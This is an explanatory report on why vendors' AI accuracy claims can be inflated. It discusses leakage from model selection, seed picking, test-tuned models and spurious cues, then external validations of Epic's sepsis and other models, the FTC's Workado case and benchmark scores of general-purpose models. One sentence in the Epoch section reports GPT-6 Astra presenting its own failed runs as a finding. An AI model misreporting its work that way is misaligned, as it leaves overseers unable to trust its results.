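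The rule for selecting a model can also fit the tests too closely. Zaveri compared ten rules, picked the one that did best on three datasets and scored it on the fourth. Across the four datasets, the rules chosen this way did 0.43 points worse on average than plain training-domain validation. A vendor could truthfully say that its selection rule uses no test data, even though it chose that rule after seeing which one scored best in the test hospitals.

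Other researchers are still looking for better rules. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) presents a way to choose which stage of training to keep, based on how reliable the model's predictions are on held-out data from the training environments.

A simpler remedy is to set aside some environments only for choosing the model. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, with intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. They used one environment only to choose the model and another to test it. In the example, a vendor that chose its version in five hospitals and reported results from five others would avoid the 2.2 points of inflation, but it would need access to twice as many hospitals.

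### One model for many environments

In DomainBed, the developer chooses a model separately for each test environment, so one dataset's average can combine the scores of several models. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of settings can raise test accuracy in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They took two datasets with six environments each, trained on three environments and tested on the other three. They then compared the test accuracy of the settings that did best on validation data from the training environments with that of the settings that did best on the test data itself. They called the difference leakage.

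The researchers computed it for settings chosen to suit one test environment, two at once, or all three.

| Test environments | Leakage, one at a time (points) | Two at once | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

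NICO++ contains photographs of objects against different backgrounds. In its first group, the settings that did best across all three backgrounds matched the top score for outdoor pictures, but they fell 0.72 points short of it on grass and 0.88 points short on water. A researcher who may choose anew for each background collects all three top scores. One who must use a single model has to accept a compromise, and for any group of models

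average of the best scores ≥ best of the average scores

The two sides are equal only if one model is the best everywhere.

In the hospital example, a vendor that picked the best of its 20 versions separately for each hospital would inflate its result by 5.6 points. If it had to use one version in all five hospitals, the inflation would be 2.2 points. Requiring a single version removes more than half of the inflation, and it is no burden on a vendor that sells only one version. With ten test hospitals and a single version, the inflation would fall to 1.3 points.

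Yu and colleagues point out that, even under DomainBed's rules, researchers can decide in advance which range of settings to search, and they may know from earlier work which range suits the test environment. A vendor that has worked with the same five hospitals for years has this kind of knowledge, even if it never sought it.

### Picking the best random seed

Many training methods involve random choices, which are set by a number called the seed. A developer can train the same model with ten seeds and report the best result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect on 1,965 ordinary tables of data. For random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, the best of ten seeds had an AUC 0.016 higher than the average seed. With 100 seeds, the difference was 0.026. There was no gain for logistic regression, whose training gives the same answer every time.

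The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the gain from ten seeds was 0.045 in another experiment in the same paper. The gain also depends on the amount of data, falling from 0.137 with 50 rows to 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. The decrease in chance error between 2,000 and 5,000 rows would have reduced the gain only to about 0.037. The figures for 5,000 rows come from a smaller group of datasets, which may account for some of the drop.

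Roth found that choosing the best of ten different models and settings added 0.040 on average, and a similar experiment still showed a gain of 0.035 with 100,000 rows. At that size, most of the gain is real, because some models are better than others.

Roth's training and test data came from the same source. In a new environment, the gain from picking the best seed may not fade as readily, because two models that agree on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. Zaveri trained the same settings with five seeds and found that accuracy in a test environment typically varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 2.3 points on the wildlife photographs and 1.2 on pictures of car interiors. If those scores follow bell curves, the best of ten seeds in a single environment would beat the average seed by about 3.5 points on the wildlife photographs and 1.8 on the car interiors.

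### Building the model around the test

A developer who knows how a test was built can exploit it without seeing any test data. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this in research on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about pictures. To catch models that guess from a question's wording and ignore the picture, its creators rearranged an older dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between training and test. The two patterns ended up nearly reversed, so that if "yes" was the common answer to a type of question in training, it was rare in the test.

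Most published methods for VQA-CP used this knowledge, on purpose or by accident. Teney and colleagues showed that even simple programs can exploit it. One program counts how often each answer follows each type of question in training, inverts those frequencies, and uses them to draw an answer at random, without using the picture. Such programs, including one that simply answers at random, beat the best published methods on some types of question.

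Two other habits made the problem worse. The dataset had no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their models on the test set and could exploit the reversal without knowing about it. To check that their methods still worked on ordinary data, they retrained the model on the older dataset, where the answers were more balanced and the trick had little effect. The two scores in such a paper therefore came from different models. A medical vendor would be doing the same if it reported one version's accuracy in new hospitals and another version's accuracy in familiar ones.

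For instance, the hospital vendor might know that all five test hospitals are referral centres where most patients have the disease. It could then set its model to predict disease in borderline cases. This would raise accuracy in those five hospitals and lower it in ordinary ones, where most patients are healthy.

### Private tests before a public one

Choosing the model can inflate the result even when someone else runs the test. The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by votes from visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test several variants there in private and publish only the scores they liked. They identified 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models.

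If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. Variants do differ in quality, so some of the best variant's lead would be real. But a reader who sees only the best score, from a test the company did not run, cannot tell that it was chosen from 27.

### Records that would show what happened

None of these practices leaves a trace in the published score, but most of them leave traces elsewhere.

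| What the vendor did | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Chose a version by its results in the test hospitals | A dated log of every training run and every test, showing whether the choice came first |
| Used different versions in different hospitals | A digital fingerprint of the model file beside each result |
| Picked the best seed | The results for every seed, or proof that the vendor fixed the seed beforehand |
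| Tuned the range of settings or the selection rule | The history of earlier projects that used the same hospitals |
| Built the model around the test | A dated account of what the developers knew about the test, and results for the same model file on familiar data |
| Tested many variants in private | The test operator's own count of the versions submitted |

It matters most that the vendor chooses the model before testing it in the target environment. An audit in Zaveri's study confirmed that testing in each target environment began only after model selection was complete. A vendor could easily keep a log showing the same thing, because training software already records times and settings, but the vendor could also leave runs out of it. A hospital or testing company that holds the data and runs the models itself can count the attempts independently.

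Knowledge of how the test works is harder to document, because a developer can pick it up in a conversation. A practical way to check for its effect is to run the same model file on data with a different mix of patients. If the vendor had set the model to label uncertain cases as "disease", its accuracy would drop on data where most patients were healthy.

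## When is a test environment different enough from the training data to count?

A vendor can test its model in five new hospitals and still learn little about whether it will work elsewhere, because those hospitals may resemble the ones it was trained on in the respects that the model depends on. This can happen even if the vendor chose the model before seeing any test results and measured its performance honestly.

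### What can change at a new hospital

Hospital data consist of inputs, such as X-rays, and labels, such as diagnoses. A new hospital may differ in its inputs or in how they relate to the labels.

Tissue slides from different hospitals show the first kind of change, known as covariate shift. *Accuracy on the Line* attributes most of the difference between hospitals in its tumour-detection task to how they stain and photograph tissue. This changes how the slides look, but a slide that shows a tumour in one hospital would show one in any other.

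In a concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) tested models trained on one collection of chest X-rays on several others. The models did well on some findings, such as an enlarged heart. They did worst on "infiltration", a loose term for a hazy patch in the lung, where the results were inverted between a Spanish collection and an American one. The two collections probably apply the word to different pictures, so a model that had learned one usage perfectly would still fail on the other. A concept shift can also affect a single cue, as when something that used to accompany a disease no longer does.

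A vendor's "new site" mostly tests for covariate shift, a change in the kinds of input a model receives. Another hospital will nearly always have different scanners and patients, but its doctors probably follow much the same guidelines, so many of the links between treatment, paperwork and disease will carry over. Research datasets have had a similar bias. *OoD Bench* (2022) notes that researchers had extensively studied datasets dominated by new kinds of input before Colored MNIST, which reverses the link between colour and label in its test data, drew attention to spurious correlations.

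### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* compares the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on familiar data with their accuracy on data from another source. In most cases, models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the other data, and the relationship was very regular.

To see the pattern as a straight line, the researchers first converted each accuracy into a position z on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is then

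z(unfamiliar) ≈ a × z(familiar) + b

where a and b depend on the two datasets. If a were 1 and b were −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would get 78% on unfamiliar data, and one with 95% would get 87%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays ahead.

A model's accuracy on familiar data often closely predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar data. On satellite images, it explained 98% of the variation, measured on the z scale. On wildlife photographs, it explained 88% for models pretrained on other pictures and 54% for models trained from scratch.

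If this held everywhere, a developer could prepare for new environments just by raising accuracy on data like the training data. It would also suggest that spurious correlations do little harm in practice, since a model that gains accuracy from a misleading cue should lose that accuracy where the cue fails.

The study's only medical dataset did not fit the pattern. Models that were about 95% accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% accurate on tissue from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, but heavily altering the training images narrowed it considerably.

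### The collapsed lung

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark on which the line appears may be unable to detect reliance on spurious correlations. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author, illustrates the problem in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) with a 2019 study of collapsed lungs. A model learned to recognise the condition from X-rays, many of which also showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube as treatment after the diagnosis, so a model that looks for the tube will miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

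Testing at a new hospital might not reveal that a model relies on a tube in the X-ray to detect a collapsed lung. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, and a tube appears in 80% of those and 5% of the others. One model looks only for the tube, and another looks only at the lung.

| X-rays from | Tube model | Lung model |
|---|---|---|
| The training hospital | 87.5% | 80% |
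| A new hospital with other scanners but the same treatment habits | 87.5% | 76% |
| Patients whom nobody has treated yet | 50% | 76% |

In the new hospital, the tube model is more accurate than the lung model and also looks more robust, because a tube is easy to see on any scanner. If many models combined the two cues in different proportions, those that relied more on the tube would do better in both hospitals, which produces the rising line. Among untreated patients, the same models would fall on a line that slopes downwards.

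Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a change of environment exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the misleading link must reverse or become much weaker in the new environment. The researchers audited leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disturb the usual links.

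A clear rising line is evidence that a test would not expose the shortcut, but the absence of a line doesn't prove that the test would expose it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break or even reverse the pattern.

The line can also appear because researchers compared too narrow a range of models. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained thousands of simple classifiers on the same tissue slides, using a method that pushes each one to rely on different features. Many of those that did better at the new hospital did worse on familiar data. This trade-off was no longer visible when the researchers plotted together only ordinary models trained for the same length of time. They also found inverse patterns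 on four of five further datasets, one of them synthetic.

A regulator could ask the hospital vendor for the accuracy of all 20 versions of its model at both the training hospitals and the five test hospitals. If the two accuracies rise together, the test hospitals may well share a shortcut with the training hospitals. However, 20 versions from one developer are likely to resemble each other, so a trade-off between the two accuracies could easily go unnoticed.

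### Averages that hide patients

The line can also rise overall while falling for large groups of patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then used a program to search for a set of examples on which the models that were best on familiar data did worst.

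A search over so many examples might find a pattern that exists only by chance, so the researchers checked each set on models not used in the search. They also tried sets of the most frequently misclassified examples. The correlation for those sets was close to zero, so the method was not just collecting hard cases.

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections of images and tested on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on unfamiliar ones was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 (about 77%) it was −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with a widened central chest or certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Subsets with a clear negative correlation varied greatly in size between datasets. For pictures in four artistic styles, the largest was only 6% of the test data.

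The collapsed-lung example shows how an average can favour the wrong model. If one X-ray in ten came from an untreated patient, the tube model would average about 84% in the new hospital and the lung model 76%. A buyer who saw only the averages would choose the tube model, which can't find a collapsed lung before a doctor does.

### The case for the line

There is still a good case for the older view. The line held across thousands of models and many kinds of data, and a large study quoted by Teney and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues allow that complete reversals may be rare. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a correlation that holds in aggregate is not really spurious. If chest tubes accompanied collapsed lungs equally often wherever customers used the product, the tube model would be right 87.5% of the time, and a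 regulator concerned with average accuracy across the mix of deployments would have no reason to object to that figure.

This defence works only if the tool will be used on the same kinds of patient as it was tested on. A tool meant to find undiagnosed collapsed lungs won't be, because many patients in archived X-rays already have a chest tube to treat the condition. Accuracy on the line is good evidence that a better model will remain better when pictures look different, but weak evidence about a cue, like the tube, that doctors create by treating the disease.

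### What pretraining has already covered

A test environment may also be less new than it looks because of what the model learned before the vendor's own training began. Developers often start with a network pretrained on a large, general dataset and adapt it to their task. In image research, that dataset is usually ImageNet, which contains over a million labelled pictures.

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of adapting such a network. One keeps the network's learned features and retrains only the last layer, which turns those features into an answer. The other retrains the whole network, so it makes more use of the new training data. If success in a hidden environment came mainly from those data, retraining the whole network should work better.

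On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the model averaged 65.5% in the hidden style when all its layers were retrained and 67.9% when only the last layer was. This suggests that pretraining had already covered much of what the "unseen" pictures required. Retraining all the layers worked better on other datasets. It scored 85.3%, compared with 67.3% for the last layer alone, on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and 48.1% compared with 37.6% on wildlife photographs.

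To test whether resemblance to ImageNet explained the difference, the researchers used a measure called the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A separate network converts every picture into a list of numbers. For each collection, FID takes the average of these lists, m, and their covariance, C, which describes how the numbers vary together. The distance between two collections is

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

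A small FID means the network's features have similar distributions across the collections. The last column of the table gives the accuracy from retraining only the last layer minus the accuracy from retraining all layers.

| Hidden environment | FID from ImageNet | Advantage of last layer only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real-world photos | 57.0 | +4.0 |
| Office-Home, art | 62.2 | +2.9 |
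| Office-Home, product photos | 78.3 | +3.8 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92.3 | −0.8 |
| PACS, photos | 103.8 | +0.3 |
| PACS, paintings | 128.1 | −14.3 |
| PACS, cartoons | 148.5 | −26.6 |
| PACS, sketches | 209.7 | −31.2 |

The pattern is strong for a sample of only eight environments, but FID is a crude measure. It rates the PACS photographs as further from ImageNet than the Office-Home clip art is, probably because it responds to subject matter as well as style, and PACS has only seven kinds of object. FID also ignores labels, so it would be zero between two hospitals with identical X-rays and opposite diagnoses.

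Damage from retraining may also explain some of the 2.4-point difference on Office-Home. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that retraining a whole network can distort features that were already good enough for the new environment. When they started from a network that had learned from pictures without labels, retraining all of it won on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%. They conclude that pretraining without labels leaks less information about the test, but features learned that way may also just need more retraining before they are useful.

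The choice of starting network can change which method looks best. Yu and colleagues re-ranked ten training methods after switching to label-free pretraining and, on the larger datasets, testing each model in two environments. Fishr fell from third to eighth, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Because they made both changes together, pretraining may not explain the whole change in rankings.

### What "unseen" means for a model trained on the web

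Training on web-scale data makes it even harder to call an environment unseen. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions, and estimated that renditions such as sketches and paintings made up 8% to 14% of a sample of its web training data. A version trained on photographs alone was much less accurate on renditions than one trained on an equally large web sample, which suggests that CLIP generalises from photographs less well than researchers had assumed.

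A vendor might call a hospital unseen because the model has never processed those particular patients' X-rays, or because it has never processed any like them. Only the second would make the hospital a test of generalisation to new kinds of image. A vendor that bought its pretrained network from another company may be unable to establish either. Salaudeen and colleagues had this problem with models trained on images and text. These models showed a positive correlation of 0.94 on the chest X-rays where other models had shown a negative one. The researchers did not treat this as evidence of robustness, because the public X-ray collections might have been in the models' training data.

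A model can fail on test pictures even when its pretraining data contained similar ones. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) found that visual similarity had only a limited effect on performance, and instead sorted test pictures by how well a pretrained model already matched them to their labels.

For a regulator, overlap with pretraining data is a problem only if it is uneven across hospitals. If the model has learned from images like those in all 20 hospitals, every customer benefits and the reported figure is fair. But if only the five test hospitals had published their X-rays online, pretraining could raise accuracy there much more than in the other 15.

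### Questions about a proposed test environment

A regulator can start by asking how the test environment differs from the training data in its scanners, its patients, when in their treatment the patients had their X-rays, and how doctors assigned the labels. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that randomly splitting one dataset into training and test data can leave the same misleading cue in both. Data from a second hospital with the same routines can also contain that cue.

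Judging how much a test environment differs from the training data is harder. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained elsewhere with one trained in the test environment itself. On intensive-care records from the southern United States, the outside model did just as well as the local ones, so the South was probably not out-of-distribution. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the outside model did significantly worse. This comparison is more informative than a distance between images, but it can miss shortcuts that both models share. If both hospitals use chest tubes in the same way, the local model will learn the same shortcut as the outside one. Distance can also miss problems: when Salaudeen and colleagues picked the test images furthest from the training data, they failed to find the groups for which otherwise better models did worse.

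The regulator should therefore also ask whether a model that used a known shortcut would fail in the proposed environment. To find out, the vendor of the X-ray tool could train a simple model that receives only the presence of a tube, the type of scanner and the urgency of the order. If that model scores nearly as well as the product in a test hospital, good results there can't show that the product examines the lung. The vendor could also remove a cue and test the product again. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) cites COVID-19 models that became much less accurate without visual cues such as hospital tags. It also points out that most research assumes a single shortcut, although real data can contain several.

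Choosing hospitals at random offers some protection against shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. Suppose the model relies on a cue that works in ten of the 20 hospitals, where its accuracy is 86%, and fails in the other ten, where it is 74%. The average is still 80% and the standard deviation is still 6 points. A vendor that tests in five hospitals from the first group will report 86%. A random draw of five has only a 1.6% chance of coming entirely from that group. But if the cue fails in just two of the 20 hospitals, a random draw of five will miss both of them 55% of the time.

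## What did outsiders find when they tested vendors' claims?

Epic Systems supplies many US hospitals with patient-record software and with models that predict which patients are at risk. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's reported figures with 22 external validations, which are tests by people independent of the vendor on data it did not supply. For all six models that allowed a comparison, the AUC in external validation was lower than Epic had reported, by 0.03 or less for three models and by more than 0.1 for the other three.

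### Sepsis alerts at eleven sites

One of the models with a large shortfall predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from tests at three sites.

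Patel and colleagues put the outside average at 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70) across 11 sites. Nine were hospitals in one network, and the other two results both came from the University of Michigan. The paper's abstract gives the total as 922,754 patients, but its table lists them as inpatient admissions, so someone admitted twice probably counts twice.

The results varied far more between sites than chance would explain. Patel and colleagues give a heterogeneity index, I², of 99.7%. This index is the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between sites:

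I² = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true AUC across sites, and e is the typical chance error in one site's result.

I² can be near 100% even when the sites differ little, because e shrinks as tests get larger, which raises I². In the hospital example, s is 6 points. With 100 patients per hospital, e is 4 points and I² is 69%. With 10,000 patients per hospital, e is 0.4 points and I² is 99.6% for the same hospitals. Even if s were only 1 point, I² would be 86% in the larger test.

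The results from individual sites are a better guide to how much performance varies. The AUC ran from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The interval from 0.61 to 0.70 describes the average site, but if sites follow a bell curve, the AUC at a twelfth site could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Different sites or different yardsticks

The midpoint of Epic's AUC interval is about 0.145 above the outside average. If Epic had chosen the best three of the 11 outside sites, whose AUCs average 0.71, that choice would explain a little under half of the gap. None of the 11 sites reached the bottom of Epic's interval.

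Epic's three sites may have been easier than any of these. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same model in four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis and the same scoring method. The model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. That 0.19 range is larger than the gap, so the choice of sites could in principle account for all of it.

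Differences in measurement could also be large enough to explain why outsiders' results differ from a vendor's. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that Epic developed the model with a definition of sepsis based on lactic acid levels. Like Wong and colleagues, they used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. A model that ranks patients well under one definition may rank them less well under another.

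The model also used antibiotics as an input, which Wong and colleagues suggest may have contributed to the discrepancy. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can infer the infection from the order, much as it can infer a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it. How much this raises the AUC depends on whether the testers count scores produced after the order.

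Rules about when an alert must occur to count as a success can greatly change a model's results. Ostermayer and colleagues studied the model during 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. When an alert at any time in the hospital stay counted, the model caught 41.5% of sepsis cases. When only alerts in the six hours before sepsis began counted, it caught 14.7%. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

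Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured the effect of scoring on AUC, using a newer version of Epic's model and 31,951 hospital stays. They scored the model in two ways:

- **By patient.** For a patient who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For anyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86.
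- **By prediction.** Every hour, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC was 0.62.

Scoring by patient ignores false alarms that a sepsis patient triggers more than eight hours before the illness begins. Patients without sepsis also have shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, which leaves less time for a false alarm. Doctors receive alerts throughout a stay, so scoring by prediction is closer to their experience. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when scored by patient, and 24 when scored by prediction.

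The drop of 0.24 is again larger than the gap between Epic's results and those of its outside testers, but it may be unusually large. When Wong and colleagues made a similar change, scoring each prediction by whether sepsis began within four hours, the newer model's AUC fell by 0.03 to 0.07.

Patel and colleagues mention other possible causes, including overfitting, changes over time and different alert thresholds. Thresholds cannot directly explain a lower AUC, because AUC does not depend on the threshold a hospital chooses. To separate the remaining causes, someone would have to rescore Epic's three sites using the outsiders' method, or the outside sites using Epic's. Until then, a regulator can conclude that the claim failed at the 11 outside sites, but not that Epic chose easy sites.

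### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retune it on their own past records before using it. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using it. Epic staff told Wong and colleagues in an online meeting that the AUC had been 0.83 to 0.86 at three internal test sites.

Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in the same four health systems. They set the alert threshold separately in each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged encounters in which the patient developed sepsis.

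| Health system | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 39% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 44% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 72% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

This time the vendor's claim held up. The four AUCs average 0.87, slightly above Epic's range, and only Michigan's fell below that range, by 0.01. But the AUCs at Epic's three sites were within 0.03 of each other, while those at the four outside systems differed by as much as 0.10. A hospital that relied on Epic's range would have estimated the average fairly well but been far too confident about its own result.

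All four systems had retuned the model first, so these results don't show how it performs as supplied. Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version in three hospitals around Boston. Its AUC of 0.86 by patient is at the top of Epic's range, which suggests that the claim did not depend entirely on retuning.

The model had a high AUC at MetroHealth but still raised many false alarms. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the encounters analyzed, and the model correctly left 96% of the others unflagged. In 10,000 encounters, it would catch about 108 of 180 sepsis cases and raise false alarms for about 390 other patients. Its AUC was lower in Oregon, but a larger share of its alerts there were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common.

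The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or receive many more alerts.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that starts outside the hospital, which usually appears in the emergency department. The two systems where most cases appeared in the emergency department had the highest AUCs. The two with lower AUCs contributed only large academic referral centres, whose patients tend to be more complex. A vendor that knew this could predict which hospitals would give good results without testing there.

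The vendor also influenced this outside test through its instructions for use. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting those cases as missed lowers the share the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the scores Epic says to rely on, but a hospital that wants to know how many sepsis patients will get a timely warning needs the lower figure.

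### Claims that nearly held

Epic's model for predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days performed much closer to Epic's claim than the first sepsis model did. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 from one site. Patel and colleagues pooled seven outside results and got an AUC of 0.70, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.73.

They still say the model underperformed, because Epic's interval of 0.73 to 0.74 lies above theirs. That is harsh, since the intervals meet when rounded to two decimal places. Epic's is so narrow only because it reflects the number of patients at one site and ignores differences between sites.

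Much of the shortfall also comes from unusual groups of patients. The AUC was 0.51 for people receiving intravenous antibiotics as outpatients, and 0.69 both for cancer patients and at a Swiss hospital. The other four results, from general inpatients at US hospitals, have a simple average of 0.73, the same as Epic reported. Three of those four hospitals are near Duke University, so this match is evidence about a fairly narrow set of places.

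| Epic model | Epic's figure | Epic's sites | Outside figure | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 3 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 3 | 0.79 | 15 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 1 | 0.70 | 7 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 3 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 3 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | Not given | 0.62 | 2 |

The number of sites behind Epic's figure was a poor guide to whether outside tests would confirm it. The readmission figure came from one site and was nearly right, while the end-of-life figure came from three and was 0.13 too high. Two of the three outside tests of the end-of-life model used only cancer patients, who may be harder to rank because many are seriously ill. The third used adults aged 65 or older and found 0.82, which halves the gap.

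### A detector tuned to academic text

Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but independent testing that the FTC cited found 53% accuracy on general text. The head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau compared the product to a coin toss. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector using many kinds of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, to make it work better for ordinary users. The FTC alleged that the underlying model suited only academic text.

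Workado's 98% figure might be true of some collection of academic essays. The FTC did not say in its announcements where the number came from, and in its complaint it called the claim false, misleading or unsubstantiated, which covers several possibilities. For a customer checking a blog post, it would make little difference whether Workado had invented the number or measured it on essays.

Workado settled the case. Under the final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, the company may make claims about the effectiveness of its AI-detection products only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years. Each violation may bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. As the FTC summarises it, the order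 does not specify which texts the company must test on, but a general claim based only on essays would probably still be misleading.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model's score can depend as much on the test conditions as on the tasks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the foundation that runs the benchmark confirmed this score using a set-up called a Provider Adapter, but recorded 62.7% with its standard software.

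Buyers often compare AI models by their scores on public benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines many of these scores into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

Epoch also tests models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

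Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of the test, in October, with 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without human help. The score is the share of items the model met on the checklist Epoch would apply to a person's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that work at this level still fails the task, since someone would have to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

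Eleven tasks are too few to rank models that score about the same. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so two models that tied could easily be 10 points apart on a much larger set of similar tasks.

Epoch's tasks also come from a single workplace. They are good evidence about how the models would do at Epoch, but another organisation might get different results. Epoch chose the tasks itself, and it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Removing it makes the test more useful for tracking progress, but lowers the average score below what it would be across all of Epoch's work.

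### Which claims get retested

Outsiders do not pick products at random, so the share of failed claims among retested products may differ greatly from the share among all products. The FTC, for example, issues a complaint when it has reason to believe a company has broken the law, so its cases would mostly involve bad claims even if nearly all advertising were accurate.

This effect can be large. Suppose that 20 of 100 products have inflated claims. If suspicion leads outsiders to retest half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80, they will retest 18 products and find that 10 of them, or 56%, have inflated claims. A regulator that applied this rate to all 100 products would estimate that 56 have inflated claims, nearly three times the true number.

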